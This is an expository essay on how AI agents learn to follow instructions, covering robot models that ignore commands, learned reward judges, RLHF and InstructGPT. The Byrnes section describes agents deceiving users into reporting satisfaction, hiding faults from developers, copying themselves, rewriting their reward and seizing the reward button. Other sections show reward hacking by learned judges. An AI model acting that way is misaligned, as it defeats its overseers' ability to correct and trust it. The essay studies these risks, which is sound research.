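*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to training. Mutual information is symmetric, so $I(\ell; a \mid v)$ also equals $H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, \ell)$. When a network learns by imitating demonstrations, the first term is the lowest loss it can reach without the command, and the second is the lowest it can reach with it. So if the uncertainty about the command is at most $\varepsilon$, a policy that ignores the command can come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible loss.

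There is a similar result for rewards of 0 and 1. If every command calls for a different action, the best policy that ignores commands does whatever people most often ask for in that scene, and its average reward is the share of episodes with that request. Take a robot in front of a half-open drawer:

| Commands given in this scene | Uncertainty about the command | Best average reward without using it |
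|---|---|---|
| Always "open the drawer" | 0 bits | 1.00 |
| "Open" 99%, "close" 1% | 0.08 bits | 0.99 |
| "Open" 50%, "close" 50% | 1 bit | 0.50 |
| Ten different commands, equally often | 3.32 bits | 0.10 |

Robot training data tend to be near the top of this table, because people usually record many demonstrations of one task in one scene. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* that each demonstration is also imbalanced, with a great many images and actions but only one instruction. Most of the images also reveal the task. When the gripper is holding a bowl over a drawer, for example, the next step is clear enough that the instruction adds little.

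Suppose a demonstration has 200 frames, and it is unclear only during the first 10 which of two equally common tasks the robot should do. The uncertainty about the task is 1 bit in each of those 10 frames, which averages to 0.05 bits per frame over the whole demonstration. A policy that ignores the command can therefore come within 0.05 bits per frame of the best imitation loss and still do the wrong task half the time. Coded reward has an advantage here because a check at the end of the episode gives that policy a reward of 0 in half its attempts.

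Lian and colleagues go further and suggest that the bound prevents a model from learning to depend on the command, which seems too strong. When the command can be inferred from the scene, a policy that uses every command and a policy that uses none take the same actions. The mutual information is therefore zero for both, and the learner's biases determine which one it learns. Xu and colleagues argue that training drifts toward ignoring language because that is the simpler solution.

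This is plausible, but it varies a lot between networks. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several robot models on the same two tasks, with a different camera angle for each, and then swapped the angles. Some models did the task that matched the camera angle instead of the one in the instruction. SmolVLA, a small model, showed no sign of this, but some versions did when the researchers replaced its pretrained vision-and-language network with others. One of the worst versions used the network with the best general benchmark scores.

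### Robot models that follow the scene

The models in these experiments are mostly *vision-language-action models*. Researchers make these by further training a network that has already learned from images and text, so that it outputs a robot's movements. Most such models learn by imitation, which makes their actions more like those of a human demonstrator and involves no reward. Instruction neglect in these models therefore can't be a problem unique to training with reward.

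Lian and colleagues trained one of these models without ever showing it an instruction. It succeeded in 44.6% of attempts at 24 simulated tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for the version that received instructions. They repeated the test on LIBERO, a standard benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks in four sets of ten. In three of the sets, each scene has its own task, and the model without instructions scored between 86.0% and 99.6%. In the fourth, LIBERO-Goal, the tasks share a scene. The model with instructions scored 97.4% on this set, while the one without scored 9.8%, close to the one in ten in the last row of the table.

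These results show that a model could do without instructions, but a model trained with them may still use them. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *When Vision Overrides Language* by deleting the instructions given to trained models. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 69.1% of the time, down from 97.1%. π0.5 fell from 96.9% to 51.7%, and its predecessor π0 fell from 94.2% to 18.5%, so some models depend on instructions much more than others.

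An empty instruction is an unusual input, so Fang and colleagues also gave the models new commands that the robot could carry out in familiar scenes. OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in only 4.7% of trials. In 83.6%, it touched the object from the task it had trained on in that scene, and it usually went on to complete that old task. π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% of trials and the old one in 65.6%. When the researchers removed the old object from one set of scenes, average success on the new commands doubled from 20% to 40%, so the models could carry out some of these commands once the familiar target was gone.

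Ordinary benchmark scores don't reveal any of this. *RageVLA* (2026) notes that recent models succeed on well over 90% of LIBERO tasks. A modified version called LIBERO-PRO includes tests that move the objects or request a different one. OpenVLA passed none of those tests but still had an overall score of 0.52. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) explains that some of the other modifications, such as rewording the command, usually leave the required movement unchanged. A robot can therefore pass those tests by repeating a movement from training.

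### Robot models that respond to the name and reach for the wrong place

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found a second kind of failure, in which the words do affect what the robot does. They recorded where the gripper first closed for six models. In the first test, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction the same. Five models almost always reached for the requested object's old position. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but it found the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

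The models could have been following the scene, or they could have learned to associate the object's name with a position. To find out which, the researchers asked for a different object in a familiar scene. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and a model called TurboVLA reached for the same position as before. π0, its variant π0-FAST and usually π0.5 reached instead for the place where the newly requested object had been in training, although it was now somewhere else. SmolVLA had shown no sign of relying on camera angle in Gerigk and colleagues' experiment, so a model that does not rely on one visual cue can evidently still depend on another.

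The information bound also helps explain the second failure if we swap the scene and the command. Once the command is known, the layout of the objects can't add more information about the action than the remaining uncertainty about the layout. If the butter is always in the same place when somebody asks for it, a robot can score perfectly by associating the word with the place, without looking for the butter. LIBERO-Goal requires a model to use the command, but its scene is fixed, so the model doesn't have to connect the command to what is currently in view.

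If a model treats a command as a label for a memorized movement, rewording the command should also make the model fail more often. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that rewording LIBERO-Goal commands, with nothing else changed, sharply reduced success in every model tested.

Zhang and colleagues then examined how the instruction influences the action inside π0.5. It can do so by two routes, one through the part of the network that processes the image and one directly from the words to the action. By a stricter count, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes.

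So π0.5 had located the moved object, and this affected its movements, but the learned association between the name and the old position usually had more influence. This is a measured example of what happened with the two-cue robot, which followed the other cue even though its instruction input was always correct. When the researchers strengthened the influence of the object's actual location and removed that of the learned association, π0.5 reached moved objects 52.6% of the time instead of 22.0% and completed 40.8% of the tasks instead of 16.6%.

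### Making the words matter

The most direct fix is to change the data so that each scene comes with several commands and each command appears in many layouts. Hermann and colleagues did this in a later experiment with three kinds of task that the agent couldn't tell apart by sight, and it learned to use the words to tell which one to do. With demonstrations, someone has to supply the right action for every new combination. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) addresses this by taking the required skill from demonstrations recorded elsewhere. With reinforcement learning, the robot can discover the action for itself, but someone has to provide a checker for the new command.

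Fang and colleagues leave the trained network as it is and exaggerate the effect of the instruction. They compute one action with it, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and another without it, $a_{\text{uncond}}$, and have the robot perform

$$a = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}})$$

With $\omega = 1$ this is the model's usual action, and a larger $\omega$ pushes the action further in the direction the instruction already moved it. When a separately trained vision-only model supplied $a_{\text{uncond}}$, π0.5 touched the requested object in 46.3% of trials instead of 30.8%. OpenVLA-OFT improved only from 4.7% to 11.3%, which makes sense if the instruction hardly changes its action, because $\omega$ then has little to multiply.

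Lian and colleagues change the training objective instead. They add a term based on

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid v, \ell)}{p(a \mid v)}$$

which is large when the command makes an action much more likely than the scene alone would. This raised success on one set of simulated tasks from 55.2% to 66.5%. Xu and colleagues' comparison on LIBERO-PRO shows what it can cost. When the command named a different object in one set of tasks, LangForce succeeded 48% of the time and π0.5 only 1%. When the objects moved but the command stayed the same in another set, LangForce managed 4% and π0.5 managed 38%. Xu and colleagues suspect that LangForce makes the model rely so much on the words that it adapts less to what it sees.

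The APT method first trains the part of the network that produces movements on images alone, then adds language. Its best version still failed most of the time on these tests, but its average success rate of 27% was higher than LangForce's 14% and π0.5's 11%. *RageVLA* instead gives the policy the objects' positions as an input, so it doesn't need to recall a movement, and reports the best results of any vision-language-action model on the full benchmark.

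Gerigk and colleagues try to make visual cues less dependable during training. They add a small classifier that guesses the task from the network's visual features, and they train those features to make the guess fail. The features keep shifting, so the words become a more stable indicator of the task. In their experiments, this often eliminated the reliance on visual cues. The method needs a task label for each demonstration, but it doesn't require a list of misleading cues in advance, which is a considerable advantage when a scene may contain dozens.

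*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes a careful way to test whether a fix like this has worked. The test starts the robot from the same scene and position each time and changes only the instruction, by replacing a noun or substituting random text. If the robot's behavior changes, the change in wording caused it.

But that only shows that the agent is sensitive to words. Suppose Hermann and colleagues had swapped their two rewards, so that the agent lost a point for walking to the named object and earned one for walking to the other. The same procedure would presumably have produced an agent that reliably goes to the object that wasn't named. With two equally likely commands, its actions would carry one bit of information about the command, as much as the original agent's. The reward determines how the agent responds to the words, and an agent can be extremely sensitive to words while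 having no tendency to follow instructions.

The robot experiments also set the command only against a habit. They don't show whether a robot would still follow a command if doing something else earned more reward, which is what "wanting to follow instructions" means here. Under Jiang and colleagues' reward rule, the command and the reward could easily conflict. If the task were closing the microwave but the prompt were "leave the microwave open", a robot that shut the door would get a reward of 1, and the update would make it more likely to shut the door the next time someone asked it to leave the door open.

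## Reward functions learned from language

BabyAI's checking code only works for commands built from a few grammar rules, and Jiang and colleagues' code never uses the prompt. To handle ordinary requests, researchers have tried replacing the checking code with a neural network that takes an instruction and a view of the world and scores how well they match. The block robot's network would receive the sentence "I'm tired, just bring me the blue one" and a photograph of the tray, so nobody would have to write a rule about the letters r-e-d.

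Such a network is a *reward model*. Companies that build chatbots train reward models on people's comparisons of answers. For robots and game-playing agents, the reward model usually checks only whether the agent has carried out the command.

### A judge that learns from examples of success

Bahdanau and colleagues built an early version called AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples). The agent moves colored blocks around a five-by-five grid. Alongside its policy, the researchers train a second network, the *discriminator* $D$, which estimates the probability that a state $s$ fulfills an instruction $c$. Training repeats these steps:

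1. The policy receives an instruction, such as to put a red circle above a blue square, and acts.
2. At each step, the policy earns a reward of 1 if $D(c, s) > 0.5$ and 0 otherwise.
3. An ordinary reinforcement learning update makes the rewarded actions more likely.
4. The discriminator trains on two equal batches. One pairs instructions with correct final arrangements from a fixed set of examples, labeled as successes. The other pairs instructions with states that the policy itself reached, labeled as failures.

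The examples show only finished arrangements, so nobody demonstrates how to move the blocks. With 990 possible instructions, the agent succeeded in 99.5% of episodes, compared with 99.9% for the best agent trained on a hand-coded reward. It did equally well on instructions it had not seen in training. But it needed many examples. With 8,000 it reached about 60%, and the best results took more than 100,000.

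The fourth step has an obvious flaw. It labels everything the policy does as a failure, including its successes. Write $p(s)$ for how often a state occurs among the examples for some instruction, and $q(s)$ for how often it occurs among the policy's own states. A discriminator that fits its training data perfectly outputs

$$D(s) = \frac{p(s)}{p(s) + q(s)}$$

so a state earns reward only if it is more common among the examples than among the policy's states. Suppose there are 100 equally common ways to fulfill an instruction, and the policy always uses the same one. Once that arrangement makes up more than 1% of the policy's states, $D$ falls below 0.5 and a perfectly correct result stops earning anything. Real networks treat similar states alike, so the effect is less abrupt, but it grows as the policy improves.

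The fix is to rank the policy's states by the discriminator's output and discard the top ones as probable successes. Bahdanau and colleagues got their best results by discarding the top 75% and using the rest as failures. When they discarded less, the agent learned faster at first but got worse after 100 to 200 million steps. Discarding too much removes near misses, which score highly and are the most useful failures to learn from. The ranking also can't separate a real success from a convincing imitation. That did little harm in this small grid, where the discriminator's output eventually matched the coded checker's 99.5% of the time.

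The researchers then had the agent arrange blocks into shapes such as a circle or a snake, a task for which they wrote no checker. People looked at 200 final states and judged 58% of them correct. The rate was 92% when the grid held only the four blocks the agent needed, and 24% when it also held four blocks of another color.

### Why a reward may transfer better than a policy

The command "go to the fruit bowl" requires a different route in every house, but fruit bowls look much the same. *From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to argue that a system should learn a reward from language and let the agent work out the route. A language-conditioned policy has to learn what the command means and how to carry it out at the same time, and the agent fails if it gets either one wrong.

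AGILE provides a small test of this. After training, the researchers made red squares impossible to move. Success on instructions that mentioned a red square fell from 98% to 52%, although nearly all of those instructions could still be carried out. Further training with the old discriminator, kept frozen, raised success to 69.3%. The discriminator had learned which arrangements count as success, and those hadn't changed.

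Fu and colleagues learn their reward by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward that would explain an expert's behavior. They had the best possible routes for each training task, and changed the reward's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_{s,a} \left(\rho^{\text{expert}}(s,a) - \rho^{\text{agent}}(s,a)\right) \nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(s,a)$$

Here $\rho^{\text{expert}}$ is how often the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\rho^{\text{agent}}$ is how often an agent that is optimal for the current reward would take it. The update raises the reward for actions the expert takes more often than that agent and lowers it for actions the expert takes less often, so learning stops when the two behave alike.

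In simulated houses that were new to the system, an agent using the learned reward carried out 36.4% of commands such as "move the pan to the living room". A policy trained to copy the expert's actions carried out 8.5%.

The comparison favors the learned reward, because the agent using it had an exact map of each new house and computed the best route, while the copied policy had to act immediately. When ordinary reinforcement learning replaced the exact planner, success fell to 8.0%, or 14.9% with extra hints that required the map. Much of the drop came from the difficulty of finding the goal by trial and error, since even a network trained on the true reward succeeded only 9.2% of the time without hints. With hints, that network succeeded 57.5% of the time, so errors in the learned reward mattered too. The result supports the fruit-bowl argument only for an agent that has a good way to find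 a new route.

### Pretrained judges and reward code

AGILE needed so many examples partly because its discriminator had no earlier training on images or words. Later researchers used *vision-language models*, which have already learned from huge collections of images and text. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) used one such model, CLIP, without further training. CLIP turns an image and a sentence into two lists of numbers, and the *cosine similarity* of the lists measures how well the image and the sentence match.

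They compared the current image $o$ with the requested goal $l$ and with other goals $l'$ that were possible in the same environment:

$$p = \frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(o,\,l)/\tau}}{\sum_{l'} e^{\,\text{sim}(o,\,l')/\tau}}$$

The agent earns 1 if $p$ exceeds a threshold, and the episode then ends. $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity count. To see why the other goals help, suppose the goal is to open Gmail on a phone with ten apps, with $\tau$ set to 0.01. The Gmail screen might have a similarity of 0.30 to "Gmail" and 0.25 to each of the other nine names, which makes $p$ about 0.94. The home screen might have a similarity of 0.28 to all ten names, which is nearly as high as 0.30, but its $p$ is only 0.1, so the agent earns nothing for reaching it.

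Wording the goal as "Screenshot of [app] on Android" produced better agents than "Open [app]", probably because CLIP was trained on internet captions, which describe pictures rather than give instructions. Larger versions of CLIP also gave more accurate rewards and produced better agents.

More recent systems simply show a vision-language model a video of the attempt and ask whether the robot completed the task. Others have a language model write the checking code. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, count this as a separate family of methods, with *Text2Reward* (2023) as one example. Given "open the drawer" and a list of the simulator's variables, a language model might write:

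```
def reward(state):
    return 1 if state.drawer_gap_cm > 15 else 0
```

This removes much of the work of writing a checker for every command, and a person can read the result before training starts. The language model could also write a graded reward that rises as the drawer opens. But the model uses its understanding of the request only while writing the function. The finished function is an ordinary programmatic reward, and the choice of 15 cm is as arbitrary as Bahdanau and colleagues' definition of "above". The function also needs a variable for the drawer's position, which a simulator provides but a real kitchen doesn't, and no short list of variables is enough to determine whether a kitchen is tidy. A vision-language model can at least work from images of the kitchen.

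### Rewards for falling off a cliff

A judge can fail to reward a success (a *false negative*) or reward a failure (a *false positive*). In the basic policy-gradient update, a false negative multiplies the gradient by zero, so the agent learns nothing from that success. A false positive makes the wrong behavior more likely, which leads to more false positives.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested whether false positives are worse than false negatives. They trained one agent with a judge that missed some real successes. The other agent's judge caught every success but also gave a small reward, a tenth of the normal one, at some irrelevant places, and that agent did worse.

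They also tested judges based on cosine similarity in three games, adding the judge's reward to the game's own occasional rewards. Both language-rewarded agents scored below an agent that received no language reward, though in one game the difference was tiny. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to fetch a key and leave the room, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs.

Similarity between a sentence and a video is a poor measure of whether someone has followed an instruction. Huang and colleagues point out that "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words. When they reversed a video, added "do not" to an instruction or cut off the second half of a two-part task, the similarity stayed high. A reward based on this similarity could go to a worker who is told to turn off a machine and then repair it, but repairs it first.

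Newer judges that answer a direct question make similar mistakes. Gumbsch and colleagues trained a simulated robot to fit a nut onto a peg, with the open model Qwen3-VL as the only source of reward. The reward rose steadily during training, but the robot never completed the task. The judge tended to report success as soon as the robot picked up the object.

In another task, placing a can, the judge recognized every success in the researchers' demonstrations but also approved 26.1% of the clips that ended before the task was done. Suppose a beginner robot succeeds in 1 attempt in 100 and the judge approves 26.1% of its failures. In 1,000 attempts, it would get 10 rewards for successes and about 258 for failures, so roughly 96% of its rewards would be wrong. The problem would be worse in practice because the false positives aren't random. If the judge approves clips where the can is only lifted,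 a robot that discovers this can get the reward every time.

The remedy in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, called Demo2Reward, changes the judge's prompt and leaves the judge itself alone. The researchers take a few demonstrations, typically three, and cut them into clips with known answers. A second model sees some of the judge's mistakes and proposes a new description of the task. If the new description gives better verdicts on the clips, it replaces the old one. The score for a description is

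$$\text{true negative rate} + 0.01 \times \text{true positive rate}$$

which puts a hundred times more weight on rejecting failures than on accepting successes. For the can, false positives fell from 26.1% to zero, while the share of successes recognized fell from 100% to 68.8%. The beginner above would then earn about 7 rewards per 1,000 attempts, all of them deserved, if those rates also held for its own attempts. The resulting policies did better across the simulated tasks. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the method worked about as well as a hand-coded reward.

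Some of the best descriptions were false. One called a blue stick red, apparently because the stick looked red to the judge when it was next to the gripper. This is fine as engineering, but it shows that the text that produces a good reward can be very different from anything a person would say to the robot.

### Why one study saw no reward hacking

Baumli and colleagues reported much more encouraging results. As their agents earned more reward from CLIP, they also achieved more of their real goals, and the researchers saw no reward hacking "within the training budget". The limited budget may explain this, since a longer run gives an agent more time to find CLIP's mistakes. Several features of the experiment may also have helped, but the researchers didn't test which ones mattered.

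The difference is partly a matter of definition, because they looked for real performance falling while the judge's reward kept rising. The nut-fitting robot wouldn't have met that definition, because its real success was zero throughout and so couldn't fall. They also report a steady gap between the judge's reward and the true one, so their judge did make mistakes.

The all-or-nothing reward probably helped, since it stopped agents from collecting small amounts for being vaguely on topic, and ending the episode stopped them from collecting the same reward repeatedly. Huang and colleagues found that a similar change helped their agents. They gave a single reward for each instruction, only above a high threshold, and reduced it when the judge approved too often:

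$$r = \max\left(\mathbf{1}[\text{approved}] - f,\ 0\right)$$

where $f$ is how often the judge had recently reported that instruction as fulfilled. If it reports "climbed the ladder" 60% of the time, the reward is only 0.4. With this change, agents in *Montezuma's Revenge* received very little for falling off cliffs. Combined with a bonus for exploring, it clearly beat the exploration bonus alone in that game, did about as well in a second and remained well behind in the third.

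But these features can't be the whole explanation, because Gumbsch and colleagues also gave an all-or-nothing reward at most once per episode, and their robot still never fitted the nut.

The comparison with other goals looks more important. A judge that must choose between "red pill" and "blue pill" has to use the one word that differs. The comparison only works if the list of goals includes whatever the agent might do instead. If "lift the can" is missing, a picture of a robot holding a can may well match "put the can in the bin" better than any other goal listed.

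The tasks were also easier to judge. One image is enough to show that an app is open or that an object is in the agent's hand, but judging whether a nut is properly on its peg depends on a few millimeters and perhaps on the camera angle. When an agent often succeeds by chance, as it might when tapping icons on a phone, real successes can also outnumber false ones from the start. I therefore expect the 2023 result to hold for goals that are easy to see and fairly easy to reach, but to be a poor guide to long or delicate tasks.

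### Silver and Sutton's proposal

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton propose using learned rewards on a much larger scale. They predict that powerful agents will learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurable things such as exam results, profits or energy use. An agent that pursues only one such number wouldn't be much use as a general assistant, so they suggest a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and outputs a reward suited to what the user wants. If the user says "improve my fitness", the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, while for "help me learn Spanish" it might use the user's exam results.

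The user would also report how satisfied they are, and this feedback would adjust the reward network. Silver and Sutton describe the result as optimization on two levels. In a simple version, the network gives each measurement $x_i$ a weight $w_i$. The agent learns the policy that earns the most under those weights,

$$\pi_w = \arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_k \gamma^k \sum_i w_i\, x_i(k)\right]$$

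and the system looks for the weights whose policy gets the best feedback $F$ from the user:

$$w^* = \arg\max_w\ F(\pi_w)$$

This approach is attractive because a little human feedback could direct a great deal of automatic learning. If the agent starts pushing the user to exercise through an injury, the user complains, and the weight on steps goes down. On a podcast, Silver made a similar point about the thought experiment in which an AI covers the world in paperclips. He said a system that responded to people's distress would change course once the paperclips began to upset them. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take a lot of research.

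### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of this type of agent, replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that such agents are coming, but argues that the plan solves neither of the usual problems: rewards that score the wrong thing, and agents that learn the wrong goal from them.

In one of Byrnes's examples, an agent could raise the user's step count by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker. A more capable agent could force the user to exercise, or bribe whoever runs the Spanish exam. Adjusting the weights doesn't help if every available combination rewards something harmful when an agent pursues it hard enough, and Byrnes calls the range of options a "100-dimensional snake pit". The top-level feedback has the same weakness, because a capable agent could pressure or deceive the user into reporting satisfaction.

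The second problem remains even if the reward is right. These agents choose plans using a learned estimate of future reward, and that estimate can be wrong about plans unlike any the agent has tried. An agent that keeps learning normally tries the plan, gets less reward than it expected and corrects the estimate, which the block robot in somebody's kitchen can't do. But the correction comes too late if the plan was for the agent to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its own reward function.

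Byrnes expects developers to miss the danger because their ordinary method works well at first. They train an agent, see what it does wrong, change the reward and try again. They can revise reward code written by a language model in the same way. This method fails once an agent can foresee that the developers will change it and can hide what they would object to. Byrnes attributes part of the difficulty to rewards based only on behavior. He thinks today's language models avoid the worst of this problem because they get most of their habits from imitating human text, but he expects it to grow as reward training shapes more of their behavior.

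Silver and Sutton's best defense is that an agent has to be weak before it is strong. A weak agent that tampers with the tracker or nags for good ratings will usually get caught, and the user's complaints will make that behavior less likely. By the time it could tamper successfully, it may have come to value the user's fitness itself. It would then have a reason to leave the reward alone, like Turner's robot that cares about trash. One of Byrnes's own examples supports this, since many people avoid addictive drugs that their brains would find highly rewarding because of what they already care about.

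This defense shows that an agent won't necessarily exploit a flawed reward, but it depends on the agent learning the right goal from its early feedback. The CoinRun agent didn't learn the right goal even with a correct reward, and the proposal gives no reason to expect better. An agent that stopped cheating also gets the same feedback as one that stopped getting caught. Byrnes accepts that an agent's mistaken goals might happen to cancel out the flaws in its reward, but thinks this is unlikely.

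A commenter on the essay offered a more practical defense, that companies will have to solve reward hacking anyway because an agent that writes impressive but worthless research papers has little value. Byrnes replied that a company could get useful work without solving it. Someone could tell an agent to earn a billion dollars, and would press the reward button only after checking that the money had arrived honestly. The agent would have every reason to do the job well until it could seize the button. That seems right for work whose results people can check, but the agent would be following instructions only to get the button pressed.

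### What a perfect judge would change

Suppose a judge that understands every request perfectly scores the block robot, but the requested block is still always the nearer one during training. The judge gives 1 when the robot delivers the right block and 0 when it doesn't, exactly as a correct script would. The judge's understanding affects each update only through this reward, so if the robot makes the same random choices, it ends up with exactly the weights that the script would have given it. It still takes the wrong block when the requested block is the farther one.

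A good judge can still help indirectly. It can score requests and scenes for which nobody has written a checker, so a designer can train on many more of them, including cases in which the requested block is far away. Those cases would teach the robot to use the words of the request. But someone still has to think to include them, and a script that scored them correctly would teach the robot just as much.

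The situation is different if the agent keeps using the learned reward after training, as Fu and colleagues' planner did. For each new command, the planner worked out which actions the learned reward scored highest, so the reward computed for that command, including any errors in it, directly determined what the agent did. Apart from confusing objects or places, the most common error was rewarding the agent for reaching the destination without putting the object down. An agent that plans perfectly with that reward, when told to move a cup to the bed, will carry the cup there and keep holding it.

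## Instruction-following through human feedback

A photograph can show whether a cup is on the bed, but neither a photograph nor a unit test can show whether an AI system has properly carried out the request "Write a story about a wise frog". Code can check a few features, such as the story's length. People, however, can usually say which of two frog stories they prefer, and *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) turns such choices into a reward. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, and OpenAI later used it to make a language model do what people asked.

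### The InstructGPT recipe

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next word of internet text, not to carry out requests. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing prompts, presumably because prompts often come in lists. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 further to make InstructGPT, which wrote the story.

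In the first stage of training, about 40 contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, some of which came from OpenAI's customers. GPT-3 then learned to imitate these responses.

Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs. For a prompt $x$, write $y_w$ for the response that the contractor preferred in a pair and $y_l$ for the other one. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters $\theta$ to minimize

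$$-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, the function that gave the block robot's probability of taking red. The loss falls when the preferred response gets a higher reward than the other. It makes the difference between two rewards an estimate of the log-odds that a contractor prefers one response to the other. If 88% of contractors would choose the story over the list of prompts, the story's reward should be higher by $\log(0.88/0.12)$, or about 2. Only differences matter, so adding 100 to every reward would change nothing.

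Finally, OpenAI used PPO to train the model against this reward on about 31,000 further prompts, with no new human labels. An episode consists of one prompt and one response. The training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining}}\big[\log\pi(x)\big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model that had learned from the contractors' examples. The term with $\beta$ is a penalty for drifting away from $\pi_0$, and it makes the policy less likely to find odd responses that the reward model overrates. The term with $\gamma$ keeps the model practicing on ordinary text, because without it the model got worse at some standard language tasks. Plain RLHF sets $\gamma$ to 0.

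Contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, on prompts from customers whose data OpenAI hadn't used in training. They still preferred InstructGPT's 71% of the time when the researchers gave GPT-3 worked examples to get it to follow instructions. Contractors even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion. A separate group of contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences.

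The researchers also compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 trained on two large public collections of language tasks with written instructions. Contractors preferred InstructGPT nearly 80% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues point out that such collections are weighted toward tasks a program can easily score, like classification. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

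### What the starting model contributes

The penalized objective has an exact solution. Take a single prompt, set $\gamma$ to 0 and define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_0)+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}$$

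The sum is the *KL divergence* between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Each response's probability under $\pi^*$ is its original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the total is 1. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that PPO only approximates this optimum, and does so best when the network is flexible and training runs nearly to completion.

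Suppose the model has just two possible responses to the French request, writing the story or listing more prompts. Then

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{story})}{\pi^*(\text{list})}=\frac{\pi_0(\text{story})}{\pi_0(\text{list})}\times e^{(r_{\text{story}}-r_{\text{list}})/\beta}$$

With a reward difference of 2, the chance of getting the story after training is:

| Chance before training | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.25$ |
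|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.0007% | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 7% | 36% | 97% |
| 10% | 45% | 86% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.97% |

At $\beta=1$, the new odds are the old odds times the odds that a contractor prefers the story. A smaller $\beta$ raises the contractors' odds to a higher power. But a response that the starting model almost never gives stays rare, and one that it never gives can't appear. This is one reason to train the model on examples before using any reward, since the examples make it more likely to do what was asked.

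InstructGPT also needed little training because of the model it started from. Imitation and reinforcement learning together took less than 2% as much computation as GPT-3's pretraining. Pretraining had already taught the model what it means to carry out a request, so the examples and feedback only had to make it more likely to do so.

The formula treats each prompt separately, though, so it can't explain why InstructGPT obeyed requests unlike those it trained on. The explanation depends on one network handling every prompt. An update that makes the model more likely to write a story in English changes parameters that it also uses for French. If the network represents "do what this person asked" in much the same way for both languages, an update that strengthens this representation in English also strengthens it in French.

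Over 96% of the training data was in English, but InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages. It could also answer questions about computer code, which was also rare in the data. When asked what a list in a short program was for, GPT-3 offered four multiple-choice options without picking one, while InstructGPT explained the list in two sentences, not quite correctly. Ouyang and colleagues did not measure this kind of generalization, and they report that InstructGPT often replied in English to requests in other languages. Still, the generalization took no extra work, whereas coded checkers would have had to be written separately for each kind of request.

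### Approval as a stand-in

The reward model is trained to predict which response a contractor would prefer, and it gets no data on whether the customer got what they wanted. Contractors have to guess what the customer meant from the prompt alone, following instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training group about 70% of the time. The customer might also want something that the end user doesn't, such as keeping people on a website for longer.

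InstructGPT's mistakes show some of the difference between winning approval and doing what was asked. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it began by saying that nobody could accurately predict the result, and listed factors such as the cannonball's size. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it cited unnamed experts who think this helps the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers say this happened because few training prompts contained a false premise.

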